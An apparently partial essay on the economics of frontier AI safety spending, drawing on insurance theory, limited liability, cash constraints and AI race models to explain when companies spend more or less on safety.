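| Lowers the chance of the loss from 20% to 10% | 10 | 11.1 |
| Lowers the chance of the loss from 55% to 45% | 10 | 9.7 |
| Lowers the chance of the loss from 95% to 85% | 10 | 8.5 |
| Lowers the loss from 100 to about 82, at a 55% chance | 10 | 11.4 |

Paying to lower the chance of a loss is a gamble, because the company may suffer the loss anyway. If the safeguard costs 10 and the possible loss is 100, the company's worst outcome becomes a loss of 110. That outcome is likely when the loss is likely. A safeguard that instead reduces the size of the loss helps the company when it has the least money.

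The case where the chance falls from 55% to 45% shows that the company's choice depends on more than the spread of its losses. The average loss is 55 with or without the safeguard, and the standard deviation is the same. The difference is that the safeguard makes the worst outcome worse but less likely.

A company that especially dislikes bad extremes will refuse this exchange. Economists call this attitude prudence because it also leads people to save more money when their future is uncertain. Eeckhoudt and Gollier showed in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention* (2005) that prudence can lower spending on prevention, since money spent on prevention can't be saved.

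Dislike of risk should make a company spend more on preventing unlikely disasters and on limiting damage, but it may make the company spend less on preventing a harm it thinks more likely than not. This reduction occurs only if the company pays for prevention out of the same wealth that the harm would destroy. The reduction is smaller if the harm falls mostly on other people, because the company then loses little when prevention fails. These results come from the theory of insurance and household safety, and no known study has tested them on AI companies.

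### When nobody knows the probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, beyond any dislike of risk. It may increase safety spending, because people who dislike ambiguity tend to give more weight to pessimistic estimates. *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* (Treich, 2010) tests this idea on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Ambiguity aversion raises that value if extra money is worth more to people alive than dead, and its effect is similar to that of a higher perceived risk of death. In a numerical example, however, the increase is too small to justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to place on ambiguous risks.

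Treich finds that ambiguity aversion has an unclear overall effect on prevention. It makes people feel the cost of prevention less, but it may also lower the benefit they see in it. The benefit can fall if a safeguard works worst when the danger is greatest. Suppose a theft of model weights would cost a company 100, and experts put the chance of theft at either 20% or 60%. The higher estimate is right if skilled government hackers are trying to steal the weights, and the lower one if only amateurs are.

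| Safeguard | Chance of theft if 20% is right | Chance of theft if 60% is right | Worth if both estimates count equally | Worth if the company plans for 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer staff with access to the weights | 15% | 45% | 10 | 15 |
| Better filters against common attacks | 5% | 55% | 10 | 5 |

A company that plans for the worse estimate will spend more on restricting access, which removes a quarter of the danger whether the attackers are amateurs or experts, and less on filters that stop most amateurs but few experts. The two companies in this example could spend the same total and still buy very different protection.

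Published results also differ. According to Li and Peter, Arthur Snow found in 2011 that greater ambiguity aversion increases spending on both preventing losses and limiting them. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-Protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2013) gives conditions under which greater aversion increases spending on limiting losses but reduces spending on preventing them.

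Perceiving more ambiguity is also different from disliking it more. In *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018) show that people who dislike ambiguity will not necessarily pay more for safety when they perceive more of it. Whether they do also depends on subtler attitudes, comparable to prudence about ordinary risk. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) similarly leave open the question of when greater concern about uncertainty justifies earlier action on climate change, and relate the answer partly to the value of research and development. A reader can therefore infer little about how large a company's safety budget should be from its statement that it "takes uncertainty seriously".

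### Safeguards that may not work

Companies are also unsure how well their safeguards work. For safeguards that lower the chance of a loss, Li and Peter find that this uncertainty makes no difference if average effectiveness stays the same and the decision-maker maximises expected utility, as standard theory assumes. Suppose one safeguard is certain to reduce the chance of theft from 20% to 10%, and another is equally likely to reduce it to zero or leave it at 20%. The chance of theft averages 10% with either, so they are worth the same, even to a company that dislikes risk. The uncertain safeguard becomes more valuable only if the company can find out whether it works before paying the full price, as with the pilot.

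A risk-averse company will pay less for a fixed safeguard that lowers the size of a loss if the safeguard may not work well. But if the company can choose how much protection to buy, this uncertainty may lead it to buy more. In *Should we do more when we know less?*, Li and Peter (2021) describe two effects of this uncertainty on effort. The first comes from preferences, because a prudent decision-maker who faces a more uncertain loss makes more effort as a precaution. The second comes from technology, and depends on whether extra effort does more good when the loss is large or when it is small.

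The 2018 version gives numerical examples in which a person starts with 10 and has a 10% chance of losing up to 6. In one, the person does not know how large the loss would be, and effort reduces large losses by more than small ones. This uncertainty raises the best amount of effort from 7.19 to 7.83. In another, the person does not know how well effort works. The loss is then largest when effort works badly, which is also when extra effort helps least. As this uncertainty grows, the best amount of effort falls from 3.83 to 3.45.

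By analogy, a company that can't tell how many customers will misuse a model has a reason to improve its shutdown procedure, because a faster shutdown prevents the most harm when misuse is widespread. A company that doubts whether its monitor can detect misuse has less reason to buy more of the same monitoring. It may do better to spend the money on testing the monitor, or on a method that fails in different ways. A sufficiently prudent company might still buy more monitoring, because its need for precaution can outweigh its doubts.

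When a technology becomes more effective on average, the best amount of effort can fall. In one of Li and Peter's examples, a strongly risk-averse person's best amount of effort falls from 2.21 to zero as the technology improves, because the remaining loss becomes too small to be worth reducing. A frontier AI company that cuts its spending on limiting damage may have become less certain that its safeguards work, or it may have found better ones.

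## Losses a company cannot pay and cash it cannot spare

The examples so far assume that a company could pay for any harm it caused and afford any safeguard it wanted. But limited liability caps what a company and its owners can lose at the value of the company's assets, however much harm the company does. A company with large bills due next year may also be unable to spare the cash for a safety programme now. In both situations, a wider range of possible outcomes can lead a company to spend less on safety.

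### Harm beyond the company's assets

Lawyers call people and companies "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. As Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, a company that must pay for any harm it causes chooses the level of care, x, that makes

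x + p(x) · L

as small as possible. Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and L is the harm. If the company's assets are less than L, a company that doesn't mind risk puts its assets in place of L. It then takes less care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none.

Shavell keeps the size of the harm fixed, but the reasoning extends to harm of uncertain size. Suppose an incident at an AI company with $100 billion in assets would certainly cause $50 billion of harm, which the company could pay in full. Now suppose the incident would instead cause $5 billion of harm with a probability of 90% and $455 billion with a probability of 10%. The average harm is still $50 billion. But in the severe case the company pays only $100 billion and the victims bear the other $355 billion, so the company's average loss is $14.5 billion.

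A measure that lowers the chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth $50 million to the company in the first case and $14.5 million in the second. The wider range of harm lowers this value only because part of the range exceeds the company's assets. If the harm were equally likely to be $10 billion or $90 billion, the measure would still be worth $50 million.

The effect on the whole safety budget depends on how quickly extra spending reduces the chance of an incident. Suppose that doubling the budget halves this chance, and that a $1 billion budget brings it down to 2%. The table shows the best budget when the harm is $5 billion or $455 billion, for companies that differ in how much they care about harm they would not pay for.

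| Share of the unpaid harm that the company counts | Value of lowering the chance by 0.1 points | Best safety budget | Chance of an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $14.5 million | $540 million | 3.7% |
| A tenth | $18 million | $600 million | 3.3% |
| Half | $32 million | $800 million | 2.5% |
| All | $50 million | $1 billion | 2.0% |

If the harm were certain to be $50 billion, each of the four companies would spend $1 billion on safety, because each could pay for all of the harm. An outsider could not tell the companies apart by watching how they handled harms they could pay for in full. A company that counts a tenth of the harm it cannot pay for does care about other people, but that concern restores little of its safety budget.

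Limited liability also affects releases. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn $500 million and carry a 2% chance of the same incident. If the harm is certain to be $50 billion, a company that counts only its own losses would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would hold the model back. If the harm could be either $5 billion or $455 billion, the company would expect to lose $290 million, so it would release the model. In the earlier release example, a worse severe outcome was a reason to wait. But harm beyond what the company could pay gives it no further reason to wait, unless it counts harm to others.

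The budgets in the table assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, and Shavell finds that this gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. If a court accepts $1 billion of safety spending as adequate, a company that spends that much owes nothing. If it spent $540 million instead, it would also face $540 million in expected payments for harm, so spending the full $1 billion is $80 million cheaper. But for a new technology, a court may not know what adequate care is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice courts compare a company with the best practice in its industry. This standard stays low if every company in the industry does little about safety.

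Limited assets can also lead a company to spend more on safety. If an accident bankrupts the company, the money it spent on prevention would otherwise have gone to victims, so its owners lose nothing by having spent it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) argue in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that this can cause excessive precaution when precaution makes an accident less likely, but never when it only reduces the size of the harm. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. If a company has a 2% chance of an incident, and a tenth of incidents would bankrupt it, a dollar of prevention still costs its owners 99.8 cents on average.

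### What else the company would lose

A company that causes a disaster may lose customers, and if it goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the loss of future profits changes how much a company spends on safety. Suppose those profits are worth $100 billion to the owners in the example. The company's average loss from an incident rises from $14.5 billion to $24.5 billion, still less than half of the average harm. If the future profits are worth $355 billion, as much as the unpaid harm, the company again has the full incentive to spend on safety. If they are worth more, it spends more than the harm alone would justify.

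This is a serious objection for a frontier AI company whose investors expect enormous profits. But Evans and Gilpatric also find that care falls further if the company is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. A company in that position protects its future by saving money on safety. Trout thinks many AI start-ups see falling behind as the more pressing threat to their survival.

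Damage to its reputation adds to what a company loses from an incident, but this loss is limited too, because a company cannot lose more than all its customers. Trout also expects markets to punish a company more reliably when an accident hurts its customers than when it hurts other people. Part of the damage would fall on rivals. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to emerge. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle because the whole industry's reputation was at stake. Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police one another, but each also has a reason to leave the expense of protecting that reputation to the others.

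Criminal fines have a similar limit because they come out of the same assets as compensation. Prison is different because executives cannot pass a sentence on to the company's creditors. If executives treat the risk of prosecution after any incident like a further $10 billion loss, the value of the measure rises to $60 million when the harm is certain and to $24.5 million when it is spread out, but a gap remains. The gap narrows only if prosecutors act mainly after the worst incidents, and even then a prosecution usually requires evidence that somebody broke the law.

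The gap would disappear if founders counted all the harm, as the last row of the table shows. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. He concludes, to his own surprise, that limited assets are not the main distortion in the industry, and gives more weight to competition, shared reputation and overconfidence.

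His guess about two people is weak evidence, and the conclusion depends partly on the size of the loss considered. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover, and that several start-ups probably could not. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. When it later filed to sell shares to the public, CBS News reported that its value was expected to exceed $1 trillion. At that value it could, on paper, pay even the $455 billion in the example. However, much of that value reflects expected profits, which a catastrophe might destroy just when the company needed to sell shares. The mechanism is therefore weak for moderate accidents at rich companies but strong for harms that no company could pay for.

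Good intentions are also less of a safeguard when companies' estimates of the harm vary widely. Trout applies an argument known as the unilateralist's curse to AI developers. If several well-meaning companies each judge whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one may release it. The more widely their estimates differ, the further that company's estimate is likely to be from the truth.

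### Whether insurers can price the worst outcomes

An insurer could in principle give a company a reason to prevent harm it could not pay for, by charging less when the company is safer. But Shavell finds that a company indifferent to risk will not buy insurance against such harm. In the example, 71% of the premium for full cover would pay for harm whose cost the company would otherwise leave its victims to bear. A law can require companies to buy this insurance, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such a requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it.

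Insurers may be unable to provide much cover. Trout, whose employer insures AI products but did not fund the paper, estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of commercial cover. The capital behind all American property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion, so the $455 billion incident alone would use up some 40% of it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover catastrophic AI losses up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market for cover much above $500 million to fail unless governments intervene. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning, quoted by CBS News, that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity and expertise of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry.

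Even $20 billion of insurance would make little difference in the example. If the insurance paid for harm beyond the company's own $100 billion, and the premium perfectly reflected the company's safety, the measure would be worth $16.5 million instead of $14.5 million.

Premiums are unlikely to be so precise. Trout finds that insurers price risks fairly well when they know about them, even if they cannot measure them exactly, but fail badly when they overlook a risk altogether. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims that year. Life insurers, who had modelled pandemics for years, came through Covid-19 fairly well, but property insurers had not noticed how exposed they were and suffered substantial losses.

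The cyber record is only partly reassuring about AI. Insurers set roughly the right total price for a line of business with many customers and a history of claims, but this does not show that they can tell a careful company from a careless one. Trout accepts that doing so will be hard for frontier AI. Insurers may have to rely on cruder signs of risk, such as the size of a company's operations. A premium based on size gives a company a reason to operate on a smaller scale but not to spend more on safety, although insurers can still refuse cover to a company that lacks particular safeguards.

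### Cash against a bad year

A company can also cut safety spending because it may need the money next year. Outside finance costs more than the company's own cash, especially when the company is in trouble, so spending cash now can mean having to borrow or sell shares on worse terms later.

Suppose a company must pay $30 billion next year under contracts it cannot cancel. It is considering a safety programme that costs $4 billion today and that it values at $4.4 billion. If next year's revenue and its remaining cash do not cover the bill, it must raise the rest from investors at an extra cost of 30 cents per dollar raised. Revenue averages $30 billion in every row of the table.

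| Cash today | Revenue next year (equal chances) | Expected extra cost of finance if the company funds the programme | Net value of the programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $28 billion or $32 billion | $0 | $0.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $18 billion or $42 billion | $0.6 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| $20 billion | $18 billion or $42 billion | $0 | $0.4 billion |

In the middle row, the programme adds $4 billion to the shortage in a bad year, which happens half the time. Raising that $4 billion from outside costs the company an extra $1.2 billion. More generally, if the chance of a shortage is q and each dollar of outside money costs an extra c, a dollar spent today costs 1 + q · c on average. Here that is $1.15, while the programme returns only $1.10 for each dollar.

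The company rejects the programme even if nothing is left to learn about the danger and it can stop the work at any time, so the reason is scarce cash rather than the value of waiting. Scarce cash affects some kinds of safety work more than others. A month's wages use up cash, even though the company can reassign the staff. Moving chips from capability research to safety research uses none, because the company has already committed to pay for the chips. Taking chips away from paying customers does reduce the company's cash.

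More uncertainty can make cash less scarce. A company that is certain to run short of cash must pay the extra cost of finance. If its revenue becomes more variable around the same low average, it might cover its bills without that finance, so the cost of a safety programme, including finance, falls on average.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from ordinary investment. Alfaro, Bloom and Lin (2018), in *The Finance Uncertainty Multiplier*, studied companies listed in the United States between 1993 and 2019. Uncertainty and bad news often arrive together, so to separate them they used the fact that some industries are more exposed than others to oil prices, seven major currencies and government policy. For example, a rise in the oil price helps oil explorers and hurts airlines, but a more volatile oil price makes the future less certain for both.

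Researchers found that when uncertainty about a company doubled, its yearly investment fell by 4.1% of its capital stock, compared with average investment of 22.9% of capital stock. Spending on intangible assets, which include research, also grew more slowly. Companies built up cash, borrowed less and paid less to shareholders. Investment fell about 60% more at companies that had trouble raising money than at others. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when credit was scarce, the average effect of uncertainty was about three times its usual size.

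The researchers also built a model in which companies save cash to avoid expensive outside finance, following a 1993 paper by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein. In the model, a sudden rise in uncertainty lowers output by 1.8% at its worst if outside finance costs nothing extra, and by 3.9% if it costs more. When it costs more, companies hold back both to delay investing and to delay needing to raise money. Recovery also takes longer because companies are still rebuilding their cash.

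The size of the effect on a safety budget is much less certain. In that model, outside money costs an extra 3% in normal times and 6% when credit is tight. At 6%, the company in the middle row would fund its programme. Alfaro and colleagues cite an older estimate that is closer to the 30% in the example. In that estimate, announcing a share sale lowered the value of a company's existing shares by an average of 31% of the money raised.

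### Why safety may be the first thing to go

If the company in the example spent $4 billion on a product that brought in $4.4 billion before next year's bill, the spending would reduce any shortage. A safety programme that cost the same and was worth as much to the company would increase the shortage, unless the company would otherwise have had to pay for the harm that year. Even a company that counts every dollar of harm to others cannot use prevented harm to pay for a data centre. Anthropic, for example, has to make most of its data-centre payments however much its models earn.

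In *The Firm Balance Sheet Channel of Uncertainty Shocks*, Zhou (2023) explains that companies build up cash after uncertainty rises, partly to repay debt and partly to fund future growth. The obvious way for a frontier AI company to grow is to build a more capable model, so cash that managers hold back from safety work this year may pay for capability research next year.

Research on a danger that may arise in five years is especially easy to cut because investors and managers cannot readily see what they have lost. While a company that cuts its sales team soon notices the missing orders, it may see no difference for years after cutting research into deceptive models. If no disaster follows, the cut will look wise. Trout argues that work on rare and highly uncertain disasters brings no reliable commercial advantage, so companies under pressure to increase revenue neglect it.

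The claim that companies cut such work first is an inference, because Alfaro and colleagues do not separate spending with distant returns from other spending, and their measure of intangible investment includes part of companies' general overheads. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies in financial distress, but distress both lowers expected income and makes it less certain. Some safety work should survive a shortage of cash, because a company has good financial reasons to keep misuse filters that its customers demand or security that its contracts require.

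### A company with ample cash

If the company in the example has $20 billion in cash instead of $10 billion, it funds its programme even when revenue is highly uncertain. A rich parent company or investors willing to supply more money on good terms can provide the same protection. But the companies in Alfaro and colleagues' study that could raise money more easily still invested less when uncertainty rose. A company with ample cash need not fear a shortage, but it may still want to wait before spending money it cannot recover.

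Large cash reserves also give a company more to lose in a disaster. If the company facing the $5 billion or $455 billion incident held another $10 billion in cash, its average loss would be $15.5 billion instead of $14.5 billion, so each safety measure would be worth slightly more to it.

What a company does after a large sale of shares could help show why it had cut its safety budget. If it cut the budget because it was short of cash, it will probably restore it soon after the sale, even if its revenue is as uncertain as before. If it cut the budget because it could never pay for the worst outcomes, the new money will probably change little, unless the sale raised enough to cover a substantial part of the harm the company could not have paid for.

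## How rivals and uncertain profits change the decision

A company without competitors can postpone capability research about as easily as safety work. A company with a competitor may permanently lose customers if it postpones capability research. Competition doesn't make most safety work harder to postpone, so greater uncertainty can lead a company to postpone safety spending while it keeps spending on capability research.

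### Which project waits

The safety programme in the earlier example costs 100, prevents harm worth 110 on average and loses 10 of its benefit if the company starts a year late. The company could also start a capability project that costs 100 and earns 110 on average. A rival is working on something similar, so the company would lose 40% of the project's earnings by starting a year late. Within a year, the company will learn what each project is worth. Starting either one now is worth 10 on average, after subtracting its cost.

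| Possible value of each project | Value of postponing the safety programme | Value of postponing the capability project | What the company starts this year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 or 100 | 5 | 0 | Both |
| 180 or 40 | 35 | 4 | Capability project only |
| 220 or 0 | 55 | 16 | Neither |

In the middle row, safety spending falls from 100 to zero while capability spending stays at 100. If the company spends the savings on more capability research, uncertainty has shifted money from safety to capability. Without the rival, starting late might cost the capability project only 10 as well, and the company would postpone both projects.

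In the bottom row, the company would rather lose part of a good market than pay for a project that may earn nothing. Very uncertain profits can therefore slow a race. Tan describes a 2002 model by Weeds in which enough volatility and technological risk make both competitors delay their research, even though either could get ahead by moving first.

The effect also depends on what the company is uncertain about. If the capability project's earnings are the only thing that becomes less certain, the company keeps funding safety. When those earnings could be 220 or 0 and the safety benefit could still be 120 or 100, the company starts only the safety project. In this example, uncertain profits cut the safety budget only when the company is short of cash or the same news also makes the benefit of safety work less certain.

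### Uncertainty about a rival's progress

Later models of AI races often start from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety. A team's performance is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the best performance wins and builds the technology, and that team's level of safety is the probability that the technology works without causing a disaster.

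Suppose one team has a capability of 3 and its only rival has 2.6. If the rival spends nothing on safety, the leader can choose a safety level of just under 0.4 and still win, which leaves a disaster risk of about 60%. If the two teams were level and the rival still spent nothing, the first team could not choose any safety without falling behind. Armstrong and his co-authors found that when the rivalry between teams is strong enough, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own capability and their opponents'.

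Emery, Park and Trager (2022, a draft that preceded a 2024 journal article) point out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that this finding depends on two extreme assumptions: the slightest lead guarantees a win, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and the loser's technology can also be dangerous.

Companies that learn they are far apart compete less and take more care, while those that learn they are nearly level cut safety to win. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races, a company that knows its own capability but not its rival's will generally take more risk than one that knows both.

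Here uncertainty itself changes how much companies spend on safety, but the uncertainty is about rivals rather than harm. A narrower range of possible capabilities also makes the race riskier, because the companies are more likely to be close in capability. Emery and colleagues also find that when the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each company has an incentive to rely on the other's safety spending.

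Emery and colleagues use the American project to build the first atomic bomb as a historical example. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay until the physicists had done more calculations and tests. Emery and colleagues think the project put speed ahead of safety partly because the government did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so good news about a rival does not always make a project more cautious.

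### Two companies and one release

In a two-company version of the earlier release example, each company earns 100 if both release their models now. If only one releases now, it earns 125, and the other releases a year later and earns 50. The harm counts equally against both companies, whichever one causes it, and a second release doesn't add to it. If both wait a year, they learn how large the harm would be, and each can then earn 10 less than it could have by releasing a year earlier.

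The table shows what each choice is worth to a company on average. An outcome is stable if neither company would gain by changing its own decision alone.

| Possible harm | Average harm | Both release now | Releasing alone | Both wait | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 or 70 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 10 | Both release |
| 120 or 40 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 25 | Both release |
| 125 or 115 | 120 | −20 | 5 | 0 | Both release |
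| 200 or 40 | 120 | −20 | 5 | 25 | Both release, or both wait |

When the average harm is 80, a company without a rival would hold its model back in response to the wider spread, giving up 10 in revenue. When there are two rival companies, neither holds back, although both would be better off if they both did (25 instead of 20). In this case, competition removes the extra safety spending that uncertainty would otherwise cause.

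When the average harm is 120, the wider spread can lead both companies to wait. A company that releases alone gets 5, but if both wait, each has an even chance of learning that the model is safe enough to sell, which makes waiting worth 25 on average. Both releasing is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to release is always 50 better off releasing too. Uncertainty therefore leads the companies to wait only if each trusts the other to wait.

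Tan builds a theory of AI races on that constant gain of 50. Let V be the value of the technology to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor. If the winner takes everything, then

value of deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

value of coming second = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A competitor deploys first whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose I is 20, π is 80% and D is 300. Each competitor will deploy once V exceeds 25, but deployment is worth its full expected cost only when V reaches 100. Between those two thresholds, both race to deploy at an expected loss. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 175 but doesn't change the lower one.

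Concern about safety can even make a company hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, going first reduces the expected cost of catastrophe by 30. That is more than the deployment cost of 20, so the company would deploy first even if the technology earned nothing.

Tan's results depend on the size of the prize and the company's average estimates of safety, not on the spread of outcomes. The value of the technology varies randomly in the model, but as Tan notes, neither threshold depends on its volatility. The model's main weakness is that the rival deploys regardless of what the company does, so holding back cannot prevent a catastrophe. Safety also improves at a fixed rate, so the competitors never choose how much to spend on it.

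*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that respond to each other as they continually choose how fast to improve their AI models. Safety advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced model gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Under these assumptions, a larger hazard can lead companies to slow down even if they care only about profit.

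Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the pace of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. The effective hazard measures how dangerous racing is. If companies start level and safety is keeping up, they cannot sustain restraint when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). When it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, racing and restraint are both possible.

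If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a company slightly ahead of its rival earns the most by slowing down if the rival will then hold back too. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up earns the leader about 1.5% less than continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier for companies that also counted some of the harm to society.

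The date of a disaster is random in this model, but both companies know the hazard and learn nothing about it by waiting. Their decisions depend on how large the hazard is. Because safety progress costs nothing and happens by itself, the model is more useful for explaining why companies delay capability work than how much they spend on safety research.

Uncertainty about rivals matters more when companies can hide their models before release. In one version of the race, each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, so it can build a lead before the rival responds. If the hazard is moderate, restraint breaks down when the lag is too long. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which stopping is permanent and ends any further risk of disaster. It finds that very slow news about a rival can make endless racing self-enforcing, and that low trust in the rival's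 rationality makes endless racing the only outcome.

Knowing more about rivals is therefore more clearly helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Emery and colleagues' model. This is probably because Emery and colleagues' companies choose their level of safety once, so discovering a close rival can change only that choice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep observing each other, and each can threaten to speed up if the other does. A frontier AI company makes many decisions in succession, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach, although it may have only one chance to decide about a dangerous release.

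### The size of the prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of developing artificial general intelligence first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. The researchers find that when more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

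Above a critical market size, companies race even though success has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Giving every company more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but it can lower or raise the risk depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few companies, extra resources may leave more room for safety work.

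The number of companies, their resources and the value of winning explain these findings without any increase in uncertainty about outcomes. The effect of extra competitors also depends on the assumption that they draw on a fixed pool of resources. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that each new company brings its own compute. If each company also adds a fixed amount of hazard, companies can devote a smaller share of compute to capability research as more rivals join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

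In Gan's main scenario, three companies choose how much compute to put into capability research, and each spends 5% on safety research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hope to gain. The sooner a company reaches a far more capable AI, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize.

Gan finds that a company accepts an extra month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. The 0.083 threshold is the sum of three parts.

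| Reason to hurry | Hazard reduction it adds to the requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Later profits are worth less today | 0.0025 |
| The company counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.005 |
| Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |

If the three companies instead chose a common research share to maximise their joint value, they would accept an extra month to reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 0.0025. They would finish in 69 months rather than the 18 months they take when racing, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

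The prize dominates the table partly because Gan assumes that racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The prize's share of the total effect also depends on the order in which the effects are calculated. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between a 75% and a 6% risk of catastrophe if the companies still count only a third of their hazard, but 39% if they already count all of it. When the catastrophe risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

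Arrival dates are certain in the model, so the spread of possible harm plays no part in these results. Uncertainty about whether a head start will win the prize does matter, because it gives companies less reason to hurry. If a head start has half its usual effect on the odds, three evenly matched companies still have a one-in-three chance each, so the expected prize is the same. But research falls from 50% to 8% of compute, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

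In Gan's model, companies gain nothing by serving customers, so it is a limited guide to real budgets. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing companies would use the remaining 75% for capability research, which would cost a real company its revenue, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The model is more useful for estimating the value of acting alone. If one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would still put 35% of their compute into capability research, and the risk would be 57%. A company that cares about safety therefore gets much less protection from slowing down alone than it would if its rivals had to slow down too.

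### Learning from a rival's release

Competition can also make companies wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release a new AI technology now or one period later. A company that releases now gains market share and learns from use whether the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, the company withdraws it after paying for only part of the harm. A company that waits can run a beta test, which gives an imperfect answer, and can learn from its rival's experience because the two technologies are similar.

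If beta tests were perfect, companies would learn nothing more from an early release. Two companies that maximised their joint profit would then both wait, but two competitors may both release early to protect their market share. If the tests are poor and the technologies carry exactly the same risk, releasing early can be best for joint profit while each company prefers to wait and learn from the other's release.

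As the probability that a technology is unsafe rises, two rival companies go from releasing it too early to waiting too long. Once that probability is high enough, neither would release early even if they cooperated. Sometimes a company releases early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out. This is more common when a company would learn more from its own beta tests than from its rival's release.

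Uncertainty is essential here, because neither company would wait for the other if there were nothing to learn. However, raising the probability that a technology is unsafe also raises the expected harm, so a wider spread of possible outcomes does not by itself explain the change from one pattern to the other. Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing an unsafe technology prevents all further harm, which would not be true of published model weights.

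The chance to learn from a rival could also lower spending on tests. A company that expects a competitor to release a similar model first may run fewer tests and watch what happens to the competitor's customers. This is an inference from the model, in which companies choose when to release but not how much to spend on testing. It would be hard to tell whether a company that cut testing was waiting to learn from a rival or was indifferent to safety, although a company that was waiting should change its plans quickly when the rival has an accident.

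### Customers who pay for safety

Rivalry threatens safety work less when that work helps a company sell its models. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the businesses that pay a provider for a safer model also compete with one another. For example, competing travel agencies might use customer-service chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

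The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses then add their own safety training and, finally, compete for customers. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. Suppose extra safety training would cost it 60 and save its customers 100. The provider would have to spend the money before bargaining with them, so it couldn't use the cost to demand a higher price. If bargaining gives it half the saving, it recovers only 50, so it doesn't do the training, even though the provider and its customers together would gain 40.

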